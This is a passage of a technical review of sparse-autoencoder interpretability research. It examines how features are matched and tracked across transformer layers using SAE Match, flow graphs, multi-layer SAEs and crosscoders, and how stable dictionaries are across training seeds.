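Uneven L0 cannot fully explain this, though. L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, yet almost no partners were rated "same" until about layer 10. Poor descriptions, real changes in the network, or both could explain the lack of "same" ratings in layers 5 to 9.

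Later layers match best in Gemma 2 but worst in GPT-2 small, where matching was judged by correlated firing. L0 may also help explain this difference, since it stays steady across layers in the Gemma 2 SAEs but rises with depth in the GPT-2 small SAEs. But the two studies also used different models and tests, so this is only one possible explanation.

The level of L0 matters as well as its evenness. Balagansky and colleagues tested five SAEs of different sparsity for each of layers 20 and 21, and found that the matched latents predicted the next layer best when L0 was about 70. Sparser SAEs reconstruct the residual stream less well, and they suggest that some matches become noisy when more than 100 latents are active.

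### Skipping a layer

If a layer did little more than carry features forward, a good permutation should make it possible to skip the layer. Balagansky and colleagues encode the stream at layer $t$, rearrange the activations into the order of the next SAE, and decode them with that SAE:

$$z^{(t)}=\sigma\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}x^{(t)}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}\right),\qquad \hat{x}^{(t+1)}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t+1)}P^{(t\to t+1)}z^{(t)}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t+1)}.$$

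The result replaces the true stream at layer $t+1$, bypassing the attention module and MLP between the two points. The rest of the model runs as usual. The tests used 100 samples each from web text, Wikipedia articles and code, cut to at most 1,024 tokens.

One measure was the rise in cross-entropy loss, which shows how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The other was explained variance, which the paper defines as

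$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\hat{x}^{(t+1)}-x^{(t+1)}\right)}{\operatorname{Var}\!\left(x^{(t+1)}\right)}.$$

This formula gives the unexplained share of the variance. A perfect prediction would score 0. If the error had a variance of 2 and the true stream a variance of 10, the score would be 0.2. The usual definition subtracts this ratio from 1, which gives 0.8. Balagansky and colleagues treat higher values as better throughout, so the formula is probably missing a "1 −", and the plotted results probably use the usual definition.

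From about layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer in this way caused little loss. The loss was smallest on web text, while on code quality dropped at the last layer. Balagansky and colleagues conclude that matched features have similar meanings, but their baselines weaken this conclusion. One baseline is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction of layer $t+1$, which requires running the layer. Another reconstructs layer $t$ with its own SAE and uses the result as layer $t+1$, without any matching.

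In the upper layers, matching with folded weights performs only as well as this second baseline, and in the lower layers it does worse. In the experiment on layers 20 and 21, it also raised the loss more than reusing the earlier reconstruction did. A badly wrong permutation would presumably do far worse, so the upper-layer result supports the claim that matched features point in similar directions. But matching isn't needed to explain the small loss, because the residual stream changes so little there that the earlier reconstruction still works.

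In a further experiment in the conference version, Balagansky and colleagues mixed the two decoders. Latents with close partners used the new layer's decoder directions, and the rest kept their old ones. Explained variance was generally higher when they swapped only the closest pairs. This is consistent with weight distance separating good pairs from bad ones, and with the one-to-one rule producing some of the bad ones.

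### What a one-to-one rule leaves out

A permutation cannot represent a latent splitting in two. If one latent for evidence in layer A becomes separate latents for court evidence and scientific evidence in layer B, only one of them can be matched to it, and the other must be matched to one of the remaining latents. A permutation also cannot show that latents appear or disappear, because both SAEs have the same number of latents and every latent is matched. A latent that vanishes after layer A can be paired with an unrelated one that first appears in layer B because neither has a good match elsewhere.

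Merging causes a different problem. Suppose a latent in layer B points along the sum of $k$ equally strong directions from layer A, all at right angles to one another. Its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.5 for four. Both values are far above what chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions, but the latent is not a copy of any one predecessor, and the permutation can keep only one of the links.

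Studies that compare dictionaries from different training runs suggest that requiring one-to-one matches often makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matched latents both by one-to-one assignment and by letting each latent take its nearest neighbour, even if several chose the same one. The two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8% (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compared single matches with combinations of several latents. In one setting, the single match passed the test for 1,790 of 2,560 pairs, while two ways of combining latents passed for 1,795 and 1,852.

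Two dictionaries for the same layer have no attention module or MLP between them, so any splits and merges of features come from the SAEs. Between successive layers, the model itself can also split or merge features. For layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2, Laptev and colleagues found that mapping each latent to its nearest neighbour by decoder cosine similarity explained more of the next layer's variance than any permutation they tried.

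### Feature-flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues therefore drop the one-to-one rule and match backwards. For each latent in a layer's residual stream, they find the latent with the highest decoder cosine similarity in each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention module and the output of its MLP. In the invented example above, B1 and B2 would both match A1, and A2 would have no successor. Several latents can share a predecessor, as they would after a split, but a merge is still hard to see because each latent gets at most one predecessor from each place.

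The three cosines suggest where a latent came from:

| Cosine with earlier stream | Cosine with MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over unchanged |
| high | high | carried over and modified |
| low | high | new in this layer |
| low | low | unexplained |

Repeating the search layer by layer produces a flow graph, which shows a latent's likely ancestors back to the start of the model. One graph traces a layer-24 latent for particle physics. Its ancestor at layer 7 has a cosine of 0.82 with a latent about datasets and classification in the MLP's output, and 0.30 with a latent about dark matter in the earlier stream. Laptev and colleagues describe the layer-7 latent as carried over and modified, but a cosine of 0.30 could as easily count as low, which would make the latent new. The boundary between high and low varies by layer and is partly a matter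 of judgement. In their steering experiments, they cut the graph wherever the cosine with the earlier stream fell below 0.5.

To check the categories against actual activations, they sampled tokens from web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. For every active latent, they recorded which of its three predecessors were active on the same token. The cosines differed between the resulting groups as expected. For example, a latent whose only active predecessor was in the MLP's output tended to have a high cosine with that predecessor and a low one with its predecessor in the earlier stream.

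The largest group, however, was latents with no active predecessor. Laptev and colleagues suggest sporadic firing or matching errors as causes. These latents and those with an active predecessor only in the earlier stream dominate roughly the first six layers, where L0 also jumps in the Neuronpedia SAEs. After layer 18, fewer latents seem to originate in the MLP and more in the earlier stream, which is consistent with the better matching that SAE Match finds in later layers.

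The choice of SAE also affects these counts. Few latents in Gemma 2 seemed to come from attention, but attention predecessors were much more common in a Llama model with a ready-made set of SAEs. For Gemma 2, Laptev and colleagues had trained the attention SAEs themselves, because Gemma Scope's attention SAEs use vectors of a different size from the residual stream. They suspect that their attention SAEs were not trained well enough.

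They also removed predecessors to see whether the later latent would stop firing. This experiment covered layers 6, 12 and 18 and about 13,000 active latents. Removing the nearest predecessor switched off the target much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five nearest, so the cosine ranking reflects causal influence even among close candidates. When a latent had active predecessors in several places, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. Even then, the target was in many cases about as likely to keep firing as to stop, which means the graph misses some of the causes.

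Flow graphs also helped with steering. When Laptev and colleagues tried to suppress scientific topics in generated text, weakening related latents across several layers worked better than weakening only the ten latents they had started from. Earlier steering work had found that strongly boosting a layer-12 latent for London made the model write about fashion. The latent's flow graph contains fashion-related ancestors, which might explain the effect, but this is a single example that Laptev and colleagues interpreted after the fact.

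Searching the MLP's output as well as the earlier stream seems to recover many links that a stream-only search would miss. Droste and colleagues found 12,139 strong causal effects among the triples they tested in Gemma-3-4B. A ranking by the cosine between the MLP latent and its target, cut to the same length as the tested list, included 68.2% of these effects. A ranking of that length by the cosine with the earlier stream's latent included only 13.8%. The gap partly reflects the test, which removed only the MLP latent and so favours links from the MLP.

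## Fitting one dictionary to every layer

When two separately trained dictionaries disagree, the cause may be the network or the SAEs. Learning a single dictionary for several layers removes the matching step, because each latent is shared by all the layers from the start. Researchers must still decide what makes a latent the same at two layers. They can fix its direction and let its activity vary with depth, or fix its activity and let its direction vary. These designs give quite different results for how many layers features persist across.

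### One set of directions for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, kept the directions fixed. They studied BERT, a 12-layer language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, so they reasoned that the vector at any layer is a sum of contributions from all the layers below, and that one list of directions should describe every layer. They pooled the activation vectors from all layers and modelled each one as

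$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the decoder directions, $\alpha$ holds the activations and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. This dictionary has no encoder. A separate optimisation finds the few non-zero activations for each vector.

To see where a latent matters, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer and plotted the averages against depth. The curves are fairly smooth. Some peak in the early layers and decline slowly, while others build up and peak late. They concluded that a strong early feature persists to the end of the network with decreasing weight.

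The curves alone can't establish this, because the 1,000 tokens may be different at each layer. What the latent responds to may change too. Yun and colleagues checked how many of a latent's 200 strongest tokens fit the pattern it shows at layer 8:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
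| Institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Unit conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

A direction shared across layers does not necessarily have the same meaning in each. At layers 4 and 6, for example, the latent for unit conversions fires on other text with numbers and brackets, such as journal citations and cast lists. Yun and colleagues interpret this as a feature under construction, but the same direction could also serve two purposes at different depths.

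The clearest example is a latent that fires on the word "left". Its direction is the same at every layer, but it becomes more selective as the same tokens pass through the layers. At layer 0 it responds equally to the verb ("he left the room") and to other uses ("the left hand"). At layer 2 it responds more to the verb, and at layer 4 its activation almost separates the two. A classifier that used only this activation identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech.

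### The multi-layer SAE

Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea with an SAE. Their multi-layer SAE has one encoder and one decoder, and treats each layer's vector as a separate training example, so a token in a 12-layer model supplies 12 examples. Training it takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same text.

Lawson and colleagues rescale every vector before encoding it and measure the reconstruction error as a share of the variance, so that the later layers, whose vectors are longer, don't dominate training. In most experiments the dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. A TopK activation function keeps 32 of them active per vector.

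For comparison, they also trained ordinary SAEs of the same size on single layers and tested each one on the other layers. These are the shares of variance left unexplained in Pythia-70M:

| SAE trained on | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 6.7% | 38.0% | 63.4% | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| Layer 2 | 65.3% | 42.7% | 10.2% | 43.9% | 60.9% |
| Layer 4 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 57.0% | 40.4% | 13.6% |
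| All layers | 6.9% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 13.7% |

A dictionary fitted to one layer reconstructs even the next layer badly, yet a shared dictionary of the same size reconstructs every layer nearly as well as that layer's own SAE. The shared dictionary may do so because most of its latents serve several layers, or because 32,768 latents are enough for each layer to have its own set. The reconstruction errors are consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing them requires checking in which layers each latent is active.

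### How a latent's activity spreads over layers

For each latent $j$ and each token $t$ on which it fires, Lawson and colleagues turn the activations at the different layers into shares that sum to 1:

$$P(L=\ell \mid t,j)=\frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

Here $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads over more distant layers. Take an invented dictionary with two latents in a four-layer model:

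| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Mean layer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A, first token | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.1875 |
| Latent A, second token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.1875 |
| Latent B, every token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pooling A's two tokens gives a much wider distribution, with a variance of 1.75, because A activates early on the first token and late on the second. B's pooled variance is still 0, so the average for the two latents is 0.875. Pooling both latents and all tokens gives a total variance of 1.4375.

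Lawson and colleagues compare these variances in two ratios:

$$\text{pooled ratio}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(L\mid J)]}{\operatorname{Var}(L)},\qquad \text{token ratio}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(L\mid J,T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(L\mid J)]}.$$

In the example, the pooled ratio is 0.875/1.4375, or 61%. It would be 0% if each latent fired at only one layer, and 100% if all latents had the same average layer. The average variance within a token is 0.09375, so the token ratio is 0.09375/0.875, or 11%. Most of A's spread comes from firing at different layers on different tokens.

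The measurements on real models used 10 million tokens. For four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, Lawson and colleagues' preprint reports pooled ratios between 54% and 86% and a token ratio of about 1%. The conference version adds a larger Pythia model, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small, which widens the ranges to 54–88% and roughly 1–10%. Latents are therefore active at many layers across the corpus, but on any one token they are active mostly in a narrow band of layers.

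### Do latents switch on and stay on?

These results are far from what Lawson and colleagues had expected. They thought a latent would switch on at some layer and remain active at later ones, because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers have written. If each latent switched on at a layer chosen uniformly at random and stayed on at constant strength through the last layer, the token ratio would be about 60%, whether the model had 6, 12 or 24 layers.

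Shorter runs are harder to exclude, because the token ratio also depends on the number of layers. If a latent fires at equal strength on a run of consecutive layers, and the run is equally likely to start anywhere it fits, the token ratio is:

| Layers per run | 6-layer model | 12-layer model | 24-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 11% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 35% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
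| 5 | 89% | 28% | 5.7% |

In the six-layer Pythia-70M, a ratio of 1% means latents almost always fire at one layer at a time. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the same ratio is compatible with latents firing at two or three layers in a row. The results are therefore evidence against latents that stay active through to the last layer, but in deep models they are consistent with features that last for a few layers, as the matches in Gemma 2 seemed to.

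A latent can also switch off while its feature is still in the stream. Suppose layer 3 writes a direction with strength 4 into a stream of length 20, and no later layer changes that direction. When the stream reaches length 100, rescaling cuts its relative strength from 0.2 to 0.04. If 32 other latents now have larger activations, TopK sets this one to zero. Lawson and colleagues mention the growing changes to the stream as a possible obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs.

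The high pooled ratio is ambiguous too. It may mean that the network computes a feature early on some tokens and late on others. But a latent that responds to brackets at layer 4 and unit conversions at layer 8 would produce the same spread, because the ratios don't measure what the latent fires on.

Whether larger dictionaries share more between layers depends on the measure of spread. The pooled ratio rises as the dictionary grows. But when Lawson and colleagues counted the layers at which a latent fires on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens, the average count fell with dictionary size. This is partly expected, because the latents in a larger dictionary fire less often, so fewer of them reach a fixed count. The entropy of the distribution, which ignores how far apart the layers are, also fell.

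### Mapping every layer into the final layer's coordinates

A multi-layer SAE can use one latent for a feature across layers only if the feature's direction stays the same. If the model represents a feature along (1, 0) at layer 3 and along (0, 1) at layer 4, the SAE needs two latents, and each will seem to fire at a single layer. Such changes of coordinates could explain the low token ratio.

To test this, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, a set of learned maps with one map for each layer. Each map converts that layer's vectors into the coordinates of the final layer. Its training objective is that the converted vector, when read as if it came from the final layer, should give the same next-token predictions as the full model. The map has the form

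$$x' = x + (W_\ell\,x + b_\ell),$$

so that $W_\ell = 0$ and $b_\ell = 0$ would leave the vector unchanged. The multi-layer SAE encodes and reconstructs $x'$, and the inverse map then returns the result to the layer's own coordinates. In the example above, a map that turned layer 3's vectors by 90 degrees would put the feature on (0, 1) at both layers, and one latent could represent it. Lawson and colleagues therefore expected more latents to be active at several layers.

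The results were mixed. The pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41%, which means less spread across the corpus. The token ratio rose in most cases, though not for Pythia-410M in the preprint. Plots of individual latents showed a modest increase in activity at several layers.

The higher token ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because its denominator is the pooled variance. A token ratio of 1% would rise to 1.75% if the pooled ratio fell from 70% to 40%, even if the spread within tokens did not change.

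The single-layer SAEs provide a more direct check. If the tuned lens had brought the layers into common coordinates, a dictionary trained on one layer should have worked better on the next with the lens than without it. In Pythia-70M it worked slightly worse. The layer-0 SAE left 40.2% of the variance at layer 1 unexplained with the lens and 38.0% without it, and the layer-2 SAE left 49.2% at layer 3 with the lens and 43.9% without it.

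This does not rule out a change of coordinates. The tuned lens only has to preserve what matters for predicting the next token, so it may leave other features unaligned. A single linear map per layer also can't undo changes that vary by feature in ways it wasn't trained to correct.

Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the shared dictionary contained several near-copies of the same latent, each for a different layer. They compared the cosines between all pairs of decoder directions with two controls, one of random vectors and one containing noisy copies. The trained dictionaries' cosines were much closer to those of the random vectors. The cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.28 in Pythia-70M and 0.18 in Pythia-1.4B. If features change direction between layers, then either the latents that represent them at successive depths are usually more than 70 degrees apart,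 or the dictionary has no latent for some of those directions.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets a feature have a different direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they describe as preliminary.

It reads the vectors $a^\ell$ from all layers for one token and computes one set of activations:

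$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{\ell}W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right).$$

Each layer then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's vector from the same activations:

$$\hat{a}^{\ell}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

The loss adds up the errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\|a^{\ell}-\hat{a}^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_{\ell}\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|.$$

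A crosscoder latent has a single activation per token, but a separate decoder direction and norm for each layer. If the norm is near zero, the latent contributes almost nothing at that layer. A crosscoder identifies a latent across layers by the tokens on which it fires, whereas a multi-layer SAE identifies it by its direction. The crosscoder's definition isn't specific to layers, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across snapshots of a model during training.

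One reason to fit a single dictionary to every layer is to avoid counting the same feature repeatedly. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that are present at five successive layers and combine to produce a third, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. Most of the links between the SAE latents would only record that a feature causes itself at the next layer.

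They tested this on an 18-layer model by comparing one crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss, which indicates a good deal of correlated structure across layers. For the same amount of computation, however, the crosscoder was about half as efficient at large budgets. They also trained crosscoders whose latents each cover a limited window of layers. The loss fell steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, with no clear point where wider windows stopped helping. Such a point would be expected if features typically lasted for a fixed number of layers.

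### How norms and directions change with depth

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents. Most norms peak at one layer and decline on either side. The decline is abrupt for a few latents but often gradual, and many latents have a substantial norm at most or all layers.

The directions also change across layers. In the note's examples, one latent keeps a fairly stable direction wherever its norm is large, another turns about as fast as its norm declines, and a third is present throughout the model but turns rapidly. Most latents' directions at different layers are much more similar than chance would produce, yet they drift substantially even where the norms remain large. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that residual connections do not simply pass the features along unchanged.

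A smaller experiment suggests how the drift could arise. It trained a crosscoder to read the stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents formed three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For latents present in both, the directions before the MLP and in its output were positively correlated on average, but only weakly and with wide variation. The MLP seems to write many existing features back into the stream in a different direction. For example, if the stream carries a feature as (1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 0.36) whenever the feature is present, the feature's direction rotates by about 20 degrees.

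Another experiment in the note makes it less likely that separate decoders drift apart mainly because of training noise. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the same layer of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The decoder directions of almost all the shared latents were closely aligned. The crosscoder design therefore does not create large differences in direction where the representations are nearly the same.

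### Why a crosscoder tends to share latents

Crosscoders can also make features look more persistent than they are. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 at four layers. One shared latent with a decoder norm of 1 at each layer adds 4 to the sparsity penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Four separate latents, each with a norm of 1 at one layer, also add 4 in total, so the penalty favors neither option. Lindsey and colleagues designed it this way to make the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They also describe a version that takes the square root of the summed squared norms. That version favors the shared latent, which would add only 2, while the four separate latents would still add 4.

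Even with the neutral penalty, sharing saves space in the dictionary because one latent replaces four, leaving the other three free to represent something else. This creates an incentive to combine anything that fires on similar tokens, whether or not it is the same feature.

In the earlier example, an upstream latent fires on 100 tokens and a downstream latent fires on 80 of them. The two count as unrelated under Balcells and colleagues' correlation threshold. Suppose a crosscoder represents both with one latent, which has activation 1 on all 100 tokens, and the downstream strength is 1 when present. Ignoring the penalty, the best downstream decoder norm is 0.8. The squared error is then 80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 16, compared with 80 if the crosscoder had no latent for the downstream property. A single latent removes 80% of the error, so training may well use a second one to represent something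 else that reduces the loss more.

The example also shows that decoder norms are hard to interpret. The norm falls from 1 to 0.8 because the downstream property is absent on some tokens, not because it is weaker. A gradual decline in the plots could mean that a feature fades, that it appears on fewer tokens, or that a related but narrower feature replaces it.

Two features that always occur together pose an even harder problem. A crosscoder could represent the earlier pair of latents for "Los" and "Angeles" with one latent whose direction changes between the layers, even though neither feature's direction has changed.

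*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that in crosscoders trained on two models, latents exclusive to one model tend to fire more densely and be more polysemantic. If latents exclusive to one layer have the same problems, they would be a poor guide to what is new in that layer.

The crosscoder in the main experiment has an encoder that reads all layers at once, so activations at layer 15 can affect what it reconstructs at layer 2. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a version in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. This version needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well as the ordinary crosscoder. Some of the ordinary crosscoder's efficiency may therefore come from using later layers to describe earlier ones, although the restricted encoder also has less information.

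Using a separate encoder and decoder for each layer also requires more computation. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a lighter design in which a small router selects one layer for each token and a shared SAE reconstructs only that layer. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they counted more than 4,000 interpretable latents, against more than 3,000 for an ordinary TopK SAE and about 200 for a crosscoder. The crosscoder was their own implementation, and they warn that the activation threshold they used may not suit it. Choosing layers at random sometimes produced more interpretable latents than the trained router did. The design does not measure whether a latent persists across layers for the same token, because the router reads several layers but the shared SAE encodes only the selected one.

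### One feature that turns by 60 degrees

An invented feature illustrates the difference between the two main designs. It is present with strength 1 on the same tokens at four successive layers, and its direction turns by 20 degrees at each step, so it points at 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees. Directions at neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.94, but the first and last have a cosine of only 0.5.

A multi-layer SAE can represent this feature with one latent or with several. With one latent, the best direction is the middle one, at 30 degrees. With two, the best directions are at 10 degrees for the first two layers and 50 degrees for the last two.

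| | Decoder directions at layers 1–4 | Squared length left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE, one latent | 30°, 30°, 30°, 30° | 14% |
| Multi-layer SAE, two latents | 10°, 10°, 50°, 50° | 3% |
| Crosscoder, one latent | 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° | 0% |

If the multi-layer SAE uses one latent, it shows a persistent feature but reconstructs the first and last layers less well. If it uses two, one latent switches off after layer 2 and the other switches on at layer 3, as if the network had replaced one feature with another. A larger dictionary makes two latents more likely, because a spare one is available to reduce the error.

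The crosscoder can represent the feature exactly, with its four decoder directions recording the turn, because it doesn't require the directions to match. For the same reason, it can't distinguish this feature from two features that follow one another. Suppose one feature points at 0 degrees at layers 1 and 2, another points at 60 degrees at layers 3 and 4, and they always occur on the same tokens. The crosscoder would again need only one latent, with constant norm and a total turn of 60 degrees. The turn would come in one jump rather than three steps, but that wouldn't reliably separate the two cases, because a single feature might also turn suddenly and one feature might gradually take over from another.

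A multi-layer SAE works better than a crosscoder when a feature starts at different layers on different tokens. Suppose a feature keeps the same direction across four layers, but is present at all four on half of its tokens and only at layers 3 and 4 on the rest. A multi-layer SAE records a separate activation at each layer, so one latent can show both patterns. A crosscoder latent has only one activation per token and writes to every layer in fixed proportions. The best fit with a single crosscoder latent has a decoder norm of about 0.5 at layers 1 and 2 and 1 at layers 3 and 4, which looks like a feature that builds up gradually on every token.

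## How much of the mismatch comes from the training seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary. A latent with no match in the next layer may also have no match in a second dictionary trained on its own layer. Researchers can measure this by training several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, so that any mismatch between their dictionaries comes from the SAEs rather than from a difference between layers.

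### Two dictionaries for the same layer

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent in the other SAE and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this test. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

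Training more SAEs reduced the mismatch only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these latents respond to something recognisable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its firing well from that description. Its assigned partner in the second SAE fires on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two latents is 0.10.

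The amount of disagreement between seeds depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in TopK SAEs with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. TopK SAEs were also less stable across seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of activations), even at similar sparsity.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had already found that ReLU SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small learn similar latents from different seeds. When they trained SAEs only to preserve the model's output probabilities, and not to reconstruct the activation vector, the latents differed greatly between seeds. Adding a loss for the activations at later layers made the latents similar across seeds again. The latents seem to depend more on the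 seed when more solutions satisfy the training objective.

Balcells and colleagues compared adjacent GPT-2 layers using SAEs with a sparsity penalty, a kind that is more stable across seeds. Seed noise therefore probably explains less of their mismatch than you would expect from the 30% figure for Llama. But their strict test compares activations, so latents with similar decoder directions could still fail it.

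### How often a latent reappears

Comparing two SAEs cannot distinguish a latent that appears in half of all training runs from one that appears in almost none. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on the same residual stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, in the same order.

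One SAE serves as the anchor. For each of its latents, with decoder direction $e_i$, the reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j\cos\!\left(e_i,e_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when SAE $k$ has at least one such latent and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The average over all latents was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their comparison of SAE types on this layer shows the same difference between activation functions that Paulo and Belrose found:

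| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAEs are more stable but reconstruct the stream less well. This trade-off does not fully explain the differences in stability, because a JumpReLU SAE and a TopK SAE that both explained 90.2% of the variance had 3.8% and 11.8% unstable latents, respectively. Longer training doesn't remove the instability either, since the unstable share of the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

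As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. A far smaller share of the latents recurred across seeds, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned than a plausible description is.

### Why 30% and 0.75 are not comparable

The average reappearance probability is also a match rate, the share of latents in one dictionary that have a match in a typical second one. The 30% for Llama comes from a stricter test, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of rate. Its "fraction paired" counts latents whose best decoder cosine exceeds 0.7, a criterion similar to that of Gerasimov and colleagues. Its "shared features" adds Paulo and Belrose's requirements for the encoder. A third measure,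 mean max cosine, averages the best decoder cosines without a threshold.

Four invented latents show how far the measures can differ:

| Latent | Best decoder cosine | Best encoder cosine | Same partner for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | yes |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | yes |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | no |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |

The first three latents pass the decoder test, so 75% are paired. Only the first passes the stricter test, so 25% are shared. The mean max cosine is 0.71.

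In real SAEs, the stricter test probably explains only part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines are strongly correlated, and that when the two pairings disagree, both cosines are usually low. Their SAEs also had eight times as many latents as the main GPT-2 SAEs and were trained on an MLP in a much larger model. There is no simple way to adjust for dictionary size, because its effect varies. On the Pythia MLP, overlap fell as the dictionary grew. In GPT-2's residual stream, a fourfold increase cut the unstable share at layer 4 from 21.9% to 8.8% but raised it at layer 10 from 3.1% to 4.0%.

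### What the unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents might be important features that each SAE finds only by luck, or they might matter little. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the SAE's output and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. They then put this reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much its next-token predictions worsened.

Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so deleting equal numbers would have been an unfair comparison. Instead, four unstable latents were deleted for every stable one, which meant the deleted unstable latents together fired about 1.6 times as often as the deleted stable ones. Deleting the unstable latents still reduced the explained variance only slightly and raised the prediction loss modestly. Deleting a quarter as many stable latents changed both measures much more.

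Unstable and stable latents also respond to different text. Typical unstable latents fire on words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran", while typical stable ones fire on "no longer" or on reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

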